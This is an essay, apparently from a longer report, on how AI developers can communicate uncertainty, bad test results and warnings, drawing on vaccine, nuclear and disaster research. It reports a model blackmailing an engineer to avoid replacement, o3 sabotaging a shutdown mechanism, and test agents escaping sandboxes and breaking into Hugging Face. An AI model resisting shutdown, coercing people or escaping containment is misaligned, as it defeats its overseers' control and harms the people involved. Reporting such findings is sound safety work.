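The largest test of the question used ordinary facts and numbers, on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than figures. For a developer, that is a small loss of trust. It is also an immediate one, since these readers did not later learn that the number was wrong, which is when Batteux's group found the benefit of stating uncertainty.

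A range probably works better than a verbal warning because it shows how wrong the figure might be, while "we are not sure" leaves people to guess. Vagueness doesn't help a speaker who wants to sound positive either, since Petersen and colleagues found that vague reassurance about vaccines lowered trust.

People don't necessarily find a candid message more trustworthy than a one-sided one. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024) surveyed 763 Germans who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Asked to pick the most trustworthy of four messages, 28% chose one that gave benefits and harms as absolute numbers, and 29% chose one that gave only the benefit, as "90% effectiveness". A developer that publishes its uncertainties shouldn't expect to gain much trust right away.

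About a third of those surveyed said politicians' and scientists' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of this group found the statements incomprehensible, and the two main reasons they gave were that the claims hadn't matched what happened and that vaccinated people kept getting infected despite the advertised 90%. These are self-reported explanations, given up to two years after the event by people who already had doubts, so they are weak evidence of what changed anyone's mind. But they show how events can later appear to contradict a figure that was accurate when announced.

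The same could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer truthfully announces that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. If people make 100,000 such requests, about 1,000 will get through, and screenshots of a few dozen will look like proof that the developer lied. The developer would do better to give the expected number of failures along with the percentage.

Wegwarth and colleagues are more critical of figures that officials adjust to influence the public. They cite Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser, who raised his estimate of how many people needed vaccination for herd immunity in steps from 60–70% to 85%. He later explained that the earlier figures had partly reflected what he felt the public would accept. After such an admission, it is hard for the public to tell whether a revision is honest or tactical.

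### When a developer's own staff disagree

In autumn 2026, some of the people contradicting AI developers were their former employees. In August, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the hazards kept working because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

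Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. But Hubinger judged current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026).

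Those two judgements are compatible, because one is about the models that exist now and the other covers ten years of more powerful successors. If, purely for illustration, the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 this year and doubled every year, the risk over ten years would be about 10%, with around half of it in the final year. A company could honestly call this year's risk low even if the risk over the decade were that high.

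Someone who had heard only that Anthropic considered the risk low would probably think Hubinger's reply contradicted that, because the rating meant something narrower than "low" does in a headline. A developer can avoid much of this confusion by stating which models a rating covers and how long it applies, and by giving its longer-term view alongside it. Some readers will find the longer-term view alarming, but they are likely to hear it elsewhere anyway.

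OpenAI faced a different kind of objection from David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After leaving the company, he wrote in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. Simon (2026) interviewed him on US public radio a week later, in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI, which had recently dismissed three safety researchers, responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

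Both sides could be right about that. Robinson's essay, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), describes a company that releases products, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. In the calculation above, his claim is that q is close to 1 over enough launches. If so, OpenAI has little to gain from sounding certain, and a promise to keep improving doesn't address his argument. It could instead tell people what kinds of failure it expects, how it would detect them and how much harm they could do before it did.

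A resignation is weaker evidence than the research finding in the vaccine experiment. It shows that an informed person disagrees strongly enough to quit, but it doesn't show that a particular model is more dangerous than its rating. Coxon and Robinson mainly criticised how the companies behave, and a company can behave recklessly with a model that turns out to be harmless. The public may not distinguish between a reckless company and a dangerous model, especially if it already distrusts AI companies and gives bad news more weight than good.

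Batteux's group counts disagreement among experts as a form of uncertainty, alongside imprecise numbers and missing evidence. A developer could therefore report disagreement too, by publishing how many of its own reviewers thought a rating was too low and why. British ministers did the opposite. According to Brown's summary in Hansard, the official line on beef allowed for no other view, and scientists who dissented tended to be ridiculed. Hubinger was far more open when he publicly agreed with Coxon, but he did so in a personal post after a colleague had quit.

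### When reassurance is safe

A developer can reassure people fairly safely if the people who ran the tests would state the conclusion the same way. Phillips criticised ministers for going beyond what their officials had advised, and an AI company's executives can also go beyond what their safety staff advise. The statement also has to include whatever makes it true, such as the safeguards in use. Brown told Parliament that ministers should have stressed the measures protecting the public, instead of giving the impression that BSE posed no risk to people.

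The developer should also know what it will do if it is wrong. The government had no such plan for BSE. On the day of the announcement, one MP asked whether schools and hospitals should keep beef on the menu, and Dorrell could only say that the science didn't justify a change and that advice on children would follow. Harman said local education authorities throughout the country were already withdrawing beef from school meals.

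Developers don't need to hedge everything. If thorough tests indicate that a model can't do something and outside evaluators agree, adding "may" and "hopefully" understates what is known and makes the developer's real doubts harder to spot.

A company with good but limited evidence could write something like this (the details are invented):

> We rate this version, with its safeguards on, as low risk for helping someone make a biological weapon. Eleven of our twelve reviewers agreed. The twelfth thought our tests were too short. We will run longer tests by March, and if the safeguards fail before then, we will suspend access and announce it the same day.

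If the twelfth reviewer resigns in February and goes to the press, readers of this statement will already know about the objection.

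## Deciding how much bad news to give

Tests of a frontier model can turn up results that its developer would prefer not to publish. Experiments on vaccines suggest that people who are told bad news openly trust the speaker more but want the product less. A health authority can usually accept that trade-off, but a company whose competitors say less may not be able to.

### The case for saying less

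Suppose a developer tests its model in an invented company, gives it a reason to misbehave and finds that it threatens an employee. A manager could make a serious case for leaving this out of the system card. The result will frighten people who can't do anything about it, and most of them will hear about the threat but not that the company was invented. Politicians may react to the headlines with a hasty law. Attackers may learn where the model is weak. The developer that tested most thoroughly will also look worst, because a competitor that never ran the test has nothing to report. If customers switch to that competitor, they will be using a model that was tested less, and every developer will have learned to test less thoroughly.

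### Whether people panic

British ministers wanted to avoid a panic over beef, and an AI company may have the same worry about its models. Research on disasters gives little support to this worry.

Clarke (2002), in the sociology magazine *Contexts*, cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German and Japanese cities after air raids in the Second World War and found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the firestorm in Tokyo. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, later studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. People usually panic only when they believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing fast, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Even then, panic tends to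 involve few people, pass quickly and not spread.

Someone reading about an AI model at a desk meets none of the conditions that disaster researchers link to panic. But those researchers studied people in floods, earthquakes and tornadoes, which tells us less about how people react to news of a danger that might arrive in three years. They may lose sleep, cancel a subscription or write to a politician. A developer might call that panic too, since people use the word loosely in everyday speech, and *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) points out that several academic fields do the same. If a hospital stops using a model after learning that it sometimes invents test results, the developer will be alarmed, but the hospital has made a sensible decision.

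Officials still fear that the public will panic, despite evidence against this. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) wrote about myths of this kind in *Images of Disaster Behavior*. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) describes how the belief that the public will panic gained new support after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as did the idea that disasters need a hierarchy of command and control. Clarke thinks the myth survives because it offers an easy explanation for complicated events. Utne Reader's *The Panic Myth* gives Clarke's example of a crush that killed 11 people at a Who concert in Cincinnati in 1979.

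The belief is also convenient for any organisation with bad news, because it makes keeping quiet look like a public service. The organisation's staff may still hold it sincerely.

### What an attacker could learn

The worry that disclosure will help attackers is better founded, but it justifies keeping only some information private. A developer has good reason to withhold instructions for getting past its model's safeguards, but an attacker gains nothing from reading that the model threatened a fictional employee in a test.

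Some findings are risky to publish in full. A developer might discover, for example, that its filter misses dangerous requests written in one language. If it names the language, attackers will know what to try. If it announces only that the filter has a gap, some attackers will start looking, but they will have to find the gap themselves. The developer could instead fix the gap first and then publish a full account, including the dates. That is an argument for a short delay, but it gets weaker the longer the repair takes, because customers are relying on the filter in the meantime.

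### What vaccine researchers found

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of giving people bad news. In preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, they compared vague messages about a vaccine with transparent ones that disclosed either good or bad features.

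People who read the open bad news were less willing to accept the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a press release about the research, goes a little further than the paper's abstract and reports that vague messages also lowered acceptance.

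So an authority that turned vague to protect its vaccination campaign would have lost trust and gained nothing. In the press release, Petersen calls the hesitancy that follows openly shared bad news "reason-based". Someone who hesitates because of a known side effect may still listen to an explanation of why the vaccine is worth having, and has more reason to listen than someone who suspects a cover-up.

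Wegwarth's survey of vaccine-hesitant Germans supports the same conclusion. Among the 265 people who said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines, about 61% felt that key information had been missing, including information about harms.

An AI company might not get the same result. A health authority can usually try again to persuade someone who turns down a vaccine, but a person who turns down one AI model can buy another the same day. People also tend to distrust industry on safety, so a company's candour might pleasantly surprise them, or they might take it for a tactic.

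Bad news needs evidence too. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports on an experiment with a revised statement from the CDC, the US public health agency, that suggested without good evidence that infant vaccines might contribute to autism. People who read it judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less. A developer that emphasizes a danger without good evidence may lose trust in the same way.

### Persuasive and balanced messages

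Companies can also be precise about a product's strengths and leave out its weaknesses, as most advertisements do. Petersen's comparison between open and vague messages doesn't cover this option. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to it in two experiments at Cambridge.

For the first, in April 2021, they recruited 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which encouraged vaccination and described the vaccines simply as safe and effective. Another read a longer, balanced version. It presented vaccination as a personal choice, gave figures for effectiveness and side effects, admitted uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. (A third group read a lightly edited version of the original.)

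The researchers detected no disadvantage to the balanced text. Readers rated its information 5.39 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.28 for the persuasive text, a difference small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.08). The two groups were also about equally willing to be vaccinated.

In the second experiment, 1,034 British adults read about building a nuclear power plant. The persuasive text came from government policy documents, and the balanced one also described the risks, the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. This time readers trusted the balanced text (d = 0.17) and its producers (d = 0.20) slightly more.

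But the people who read the persuasive text were more in favour of the plant than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the message less. Kerr and colleagues didn't ask about support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it.

This result is the closest these experiments come to evidence about regulation, because a power plant, unlike a vaccination, is a collective decision. A developer that describes the dangers of its models alongside the benefits should expect less public support for leaving it unregulated, which is a real disadvantage for the company. The result doesn't show whether the resulting law would be hasty, but legislators who have read the balanced account at least know more than those who have read the persuasive one.

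In both experiments, people's existing opinions mattered a good deal. Readers who were sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced texts more than the persuasive ones. Among readers already in favour, the text made little difference, except that the strongest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. A developer might therefore gain little trust by listing its model's faults to software enthusiasts, but might gain more by listing them to a parents' group or a trade union.

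Kerr's team didn't tell participants who had produced the texts, whereas readers of a launch post know who wrote it. All the persuasive texts also argued in favour of something, so the results don't show how people would respond to a one-sided warning.

### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card with its new model, Claude Opus 4. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the test that got most of the attention. Anthropic's testers put the model in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with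 the replacement.

The testers had built the scenario to force the model to choose between accepting deactivation and manipulating someone. The result therefore shows that the model could choose blackmail under pressure, but not how often a customer would see anything similar. In another test, the model alerted the authorities that someone was using it for "unethical" purposes.

News headlines said that Opus 4 "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, people attacked Anthropic over what they called the model's "ratting behavior", and some pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Anthropic had launched Opus 4 with stricter safety protocols than any of its earlier models, but some people didn't find this reassuring enough.

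Goldman thought Anthropic was right to publish, but feared that other companies would see the backlash and decide to say less. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, had told Goldman before the launch that the company wanted a "race to the top", in which its openness would push other developers to be safer.

Goldman also mentions two cases in which other companies disclosed less. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) only weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and didn't need one.

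Both happened before the backlash against Anthropic, so the backlash can't have caused them. They show that developers already had reasons to publish late or not at all, and that doing so also draws criticism, though a missing document is less newsworthy than a report of blackmail.

Developers don't seem to have generally retreated from disclosure since then. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card on launch day, and in its August 2026 risk report Anthropic admitted to a gap of almost a year in its safeguards. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer can publish promptly and still leave out the worst results. We also can't tell from a week of complaints on social media whether Anthropic lost customers over Opus 4.

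Most people won't have heard of a test until one company publishes a bad result, and they will then connect the result only with that company. A sophisticated customer would assume that a competitor's model might do much the same, and would think no worse of the company that had checked. If most customers reasoned like that, the penalty for disclosure would largely disappear.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, argued that the people who need this information are a small minority who follow the technology in order to prevent harm. That is a good reason to write a long technical document for them. It is a poor reason to leave everyone else with the headlines. A developer with a similar result could put something like this in its launch post (the details are invented):

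> We tested whether the model would harm someone to avoid being switched off. In a made-up company, where we had left it few other options, it threatened an engineer in 31 of 50 runs. We have not found this in ordinary use, but we have not looked at enough cases to rule it out. Until we have, we advise against letting it send emails that nobody has checked.

Some readers will remember only the threat, but the others will know what the company did, how often the model misbehaved and what they should do about it.

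### Warnings to chatbot users

Bad news can also appear as a label inside the product. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, that is, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

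One group of participants saw no label. A second group saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels compared with no label, in standard deviations.

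| What the researchers measured | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Users' belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

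The warnings made people think a little less of the chatbot, which took their side of the argument, but there is no clear sign that the warnings made people less likely to agree with it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection. A small benefit is still possible, because the researchers had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more, and they couldn't do so for three of the four results in the last two rows.

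In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried more specific warnings. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged replies as, for example, overconfident or flattering, and highlighted the words at fault. After two weeks nearly all the users reported being more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found that awareness alone didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour.

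These studies tested product warnings, which people see while they are busy with something else. A company announcement often reaches people before they have decided whether to use the model. Ibrahim's team also measured trust in the chatbot, while Petersen's measured trust in the authority behind the vaccine. Their findings are compatible, since people may think less of a product after a warning and more of whoever gave it.

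The bottom two rows show the more awkward result for developers. If a model flatters its users into thinking they are always right, a company that tells them about the flattery may lose some repeat business without protecting anyone much. It would still need to change the model.

### When candour pays

A developer that publishes a bad result may lose sales in the short term but gain trust that helps it later. Whether this is worthwhile for the company depends partly on how likely the result is to come out anyway.

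Call the profit it loses by publishing C, the later value of the trust it gains T, and the later loss if someone else exposes the result E. If p is the chance of exposure, publishing pays when

C − T < pE.

Suppose publishing bad news would cost a company $20 million in sales and earn it trust worth $5 million, while exposure by somebody else would cost it $60 million. These figures are invented and based on the assumption that people judge a company more harshly when others break the news. Publishing then pays if the chance of exposure is above 25%.

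Impatience greatly raises the chance of exposure needed to make publishing the better choice. If the company values money next year at half as much as money now, because it is about to sell shares or is short of cash, that chance has to be above about 58%. What competitors publish matters even more. If they all had to publish the same test, customers would have less reason to leave, and the cost in sales might fall to $8 million. A patient company would then do better to publish even if the chance of exposure were just above 5%.

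Outside researchers and departing employees make it more likely that bad news a developer withholds will come out. In May 2025, OpenAI opened a website called the Safety Evaluations Hub to show how it tests its models. Within days, Goldman reports, the research firm Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. If a dozen testers know about a problem and some of them think the public should hear about it, it is unlikely to stay secret for long.

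The value of trust is the hardest number to estimate. Stedtnitz et al. gave 2,165 people figures for an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020. Adding a range to the figures didn't put people off at first. When the vaccine later turned out worse than expected but still within the range, the people who had seen the range lost less confidence in it. Batteux and colleagues found a similar benefit for trust in the speaker. Both experiments tested admissions of uncertainty, which are easier to forgive than an admission that a model threatened someone, and neither estimated how much trust is worth. A developer might get a better estimate from its own records by checking whether customers who read its system cards stay longer after something goes wrong.

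The calculation covers only the company's own money. If the bad result is that a model can help to poison a water supply, most of the people at risk aren't customers, and their losses aren't included in C, T or E. A developer that takes those losses seriously will sometimes publish the result even when it calculates that withholding it would cost the company less.

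## Deciding when to warn

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model is dangerous. If it waits for proof before warning anyone, an attack may happen first. If it warns about every model, customers lose useful software and people may stop listening. How likely a danger must be to justify a warning depends on how much harm a missed warning or a false alarm would do.

### The warning threshold

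Call the probability that the model is dangerous p. If the developer warns about a harmless model, the false alarm costs C_false, which includes lost sales and needless worry. If it reassures people about a dangerous one, the miss costs C_miss. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of reassuring is p × C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

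which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%.

This version assumes that a correct warning prevents all the harm. Usually some harm happens anyway, so C_miss should include only the harm that a warning would have prevented. If a warning would have prevented half the harm in the first example, a miss is four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to 18%.

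The threshold also depends on whose costs the developer counts. Suppose a false alarm would cost a company $30 million, and a miss would cost it $70 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the company counts only its own money, it should warn when the danger is more than 30% likely. If the miss would also cost other people $2.9 billion, the threshold for society as a whole is 1%. Between 1% and 30%, the company would save money by keeping quiet about a danger the public would want to know about.

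False alarms can hurt outsiders too, for example by keeping a good security tool from a hospital. Anthropic has made a related argument about pausing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company withdrew its commitment to pause training of models it could not control. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. If so, an unnecessary pause does harm beyond the developer's lost sales, and the threshold for pausing should be higher. This conclusion suits a company that would rather not pause, but it could still be correct. The argument is weaker against warnings, because a developer can warn people without stopping work.

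In practice, a developer can choose among several responses, and those that take few resources make sense at much lower probabilities than those that take many. In this invented example, each row includes only what that step adds to the one above it.

| Step | Cost if the model is harmless | Loss from skipping the step if the model is dangerous | Take the step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell outside testers and the government | $1 million | $99 million | 1% |
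| Restrict the risky features for a month | $50 million | $450 million | 10% |
| Withhold the whole model for a year | $600 million | $900 million | 40% |

A developer that considers only the last row may do nothing until it is fairly sure of the danger, even though it should have called in the testers much earlier.

### Why a sound policy can look like exaggeration

With a threshold of 10%, nine out of ten warnings issued at the threshold will be false. Warnings about more likely dangers will be right more often. If the probabilities behind a developer's warnings were spread evenly between 10% and 100%, about 45% of the warnings would be false. But if most models are harmless, many warnings will probably fall near the bottom of that range.

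A developer that issues ten independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being wrong every time. In that case, critics could cite ten warnings of trouble that never came, even though the developer had followed a sensible rule throughout.

A developer that thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can break into hospital networks overstates the danger if it announces that the model can. It can warn without overstating by giving the 10% estimate and explaining that it is restricting access because an attack would do so much harm. The common phrase "we cannot rule out" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%, so readers have to guess how worried the developer is.

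Outsiders can learn less than they might expect from a run of false alarms. Suppose one in ten of a careful developer's warnings comes true, compared with one in a hundred of an exaggerator's, and a journalist thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. After one false alarm, the journalist should lower the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 48%, and after ten in a row, to 28%. If the eleventh warning comes true, the probability should rise to 79%.

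A developer's warnings would be easier to judge if it published a probability with each one, because people could compare those probabilities with what happened. Judging them would still take years, since a company that warns about two models a year issues only ten warnings in five years.

### Slovic's experiment on good and bad news

The calculation so far leaves out how people react. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is slow to build and can be "destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". Slovic's team had asked about a hundred people how each of 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers.

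White and Eiser reanalysed the answers, which ran from −7 to +7, in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (2005). Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07, so bad news had about one and a half times the effect. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised it the most.

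The gap between the effects of good and bad news was smaller for policies than for single events. Good news about a policy, such as careful training of employees, raised trust by 3.64, while good news about a single event raised it by 2.50. Bad news lowered trust by 4.35 when it concerned a policy and by 5.10 when it concerned a single event. In a follow-up with 36 people, designed for this comparison, good and bad policies had effects of almost equal size. Eiser and White advise managers who want trust to describe good policies rather than isolated good deeds. For an AI developer, that could mean publishing in advance what would lead it to issue a warning. People might then see even a false alarm as the company keeping to its policy.

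### People who already trust the industry

Slovic's participants were judging nuclear power, which many people already disliked. They may have given bad news more weight because it agreed with their existing views.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but much of the difference was explained by people with clear views for or against the food, who mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect among people in the middle.

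In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002, *New Information and Social Trust*) found that people who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, these people also found bad news more informative than good. A developer with a poor reputation therefore can't expect its critics to respond to good news as its supporters do.

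Eiser and White found that good news about pharmaceutical companies had a larger effect than bad news. In research on food additives, good news about vitamins also tended to have more effect, and bad news about colourings outweighed good news only among people who already disliked them.

Eiser and colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. Trust doesn't always collapse after one disaster, at least when it happens in another country under different managers.

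### What polls suggest about AI companies

Recent polls suggest that public trust in AI companies is closer to trust in nuclear operators than in drug makers. The opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most US voters don't trust the people who run AI companies to put society's interests first. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes surveys in the United States and Europe in which respondents distrusted both AI and the executives promoting it.

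Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on AI and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Scripps News reports that 64% think AI is developing too fast (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

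The research on existing attitudes predicts that bad news about an AI company will affect the 52% more than good news will. The British survey on food suggests that the same may be true of the 37% in the middle. Enthusiasts could show the opposite pattern, and a developer that listens mainly to them may underestimate how badly the wider public will react to its mistakes.

This prediction is rough, because someone can worry about AI and still trust a particular company. Opinion about AI may also be less settled than opinion about nuclear power was. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. Some of that change may be polling error, but such a shift would be unlikely if each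 piece of bad news did lasting damage.

### Which mistakes people forgive

People don't seem to treat a mistaken warning like other bad news about a developer's judgement. Eiser and White showed 64 people eight events at a nuclear plant. These were a hit, a miss, a false alarm and an all clear, each in one version where managers were open about it and another where they weren't. In the open false alarm, managers shut the plant and warned residents of an incident that turned out to be a faulty warning system. In the concealed one, they evacuated employees because of a suspected fire and never told the neighbours.

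| How the managers acted | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Open about the event | +0.22 |
| Not open about it | −0.80 |
| Judged the situation dangerous (hits and false alarms) | +0.37 |
| Judged the situation safe (all clears and misses) | about −0.95 |
| Judged correctly | −0.19 |
| Judged incorrectly | −0.39 |

The working paper gives −1.96 for "safe" judgements, which is probably a misprint for −0.96. Each pair of rows covers the same eight events, so each pair should have the same overall average. The other two pairs average −0.29, so the figure for "safe" judgements should be about −0.95.

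Being open and leaning towards caution both made a clear difference to trust. Being right made no clear difference, since the gap between −0.19 and −0.39 could be due to chance. The main reason was that admitted false alarms raised trust, even more than openly reported hits did. Concealed false alarms didn't lower trust, while concealed misses lowered it by far the most. Trust fell much less when managers admitted a miss, even when they had ignored a corroding tank that then leaked toxic material.

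White and Eiser (2006) call the rise in trust a "False Alarm Effect" in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, the published version of this research. A plausible explanation is that shutting down a plant over a doubtful signal shows that a manager puts safety before output, while a correct guess may only show luck.

In a further experiment, when one doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people lost some trust in doctors in general as well. If the same happens with AI, a developer that wrongly reassures the public will damage its competitors' reputations too. The developer then bears only part of the harm from its mistake, which is another reason it may set its threshold for warning too high.

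These events were imaginary, and participants knew for certain whether each alarm had been false. The nuclear results are still encouraging for AI developers, because they show that a cautious mistake can raise trust even in an unpopular industry. But the managers in the experiment gained nothing by making their plant sound dangerous, whereas an AI company may attract customers by making its models sound dangerous.

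### Repeated false alarms

Participants in each of those experiments answered questions about one event at a time. Citing the boy who cried wolf, Eiser and White expect people to tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row.

American tornado warnings are better evidence of how repeated false alarms affect people, because about three-quarters of them are false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the country with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. It estimated that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. One would expect this if people had learned to ignore warnings.

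*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people's estimates of the rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated how careful they were. The casualty study counted real deaths and injuries, but it didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

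Research on automated alarms falls somewhere between these results. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* summarises it when discussing software that checks pills. False alarms lower trust in such systems, but typically by less than misses do, so designers often let the software flag too much rather than too little. These findings concern trust in machines, which can't gain trust by admitting a mistake as a plant manager can.

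If repeated false alarms do weaken people's response, C_false should include the harm from some people ignoring the next warning, and the threshold should be higher for a developer that warns often. But the effect would have to be very large to justify silence about a severe danger. Suppose each false alarm costs $30 million directly and another $30 million by making later warnings less effective. If a miss costs $2.97 billion, the threshold rises only from 1% to about 2%.

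The tornado studies may have little relevance to members of the public who hear a few AI warnings a year, but they are more relevant to hospital security staff, who may have to work a weekend each time a developer announces a dangerous new capability. Those staff get less feedback than people in tornado country, who can see the next day whether a tornado came. If no attack follows an AI warning, the model may have been harmless, or the precautions may have worked. A developer that later finds its warning was wrong should tell the staff, because they may have no other way to know.

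### OpenAI's decision to slow Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

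OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and extended its monitoring. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

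OpenAI had just been reminded of what could happen if it missed a danger. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents the company was testing had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. In one case, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests, and Astra was not involved.

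The caution was expensive, although OpenAI published no total cost. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned training run. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Not all of this expense came from the Astra warning, because the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

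On 1 September the company went further and judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system. In another test, it found two previously unknown flaws in a browser component and used them in an attack.

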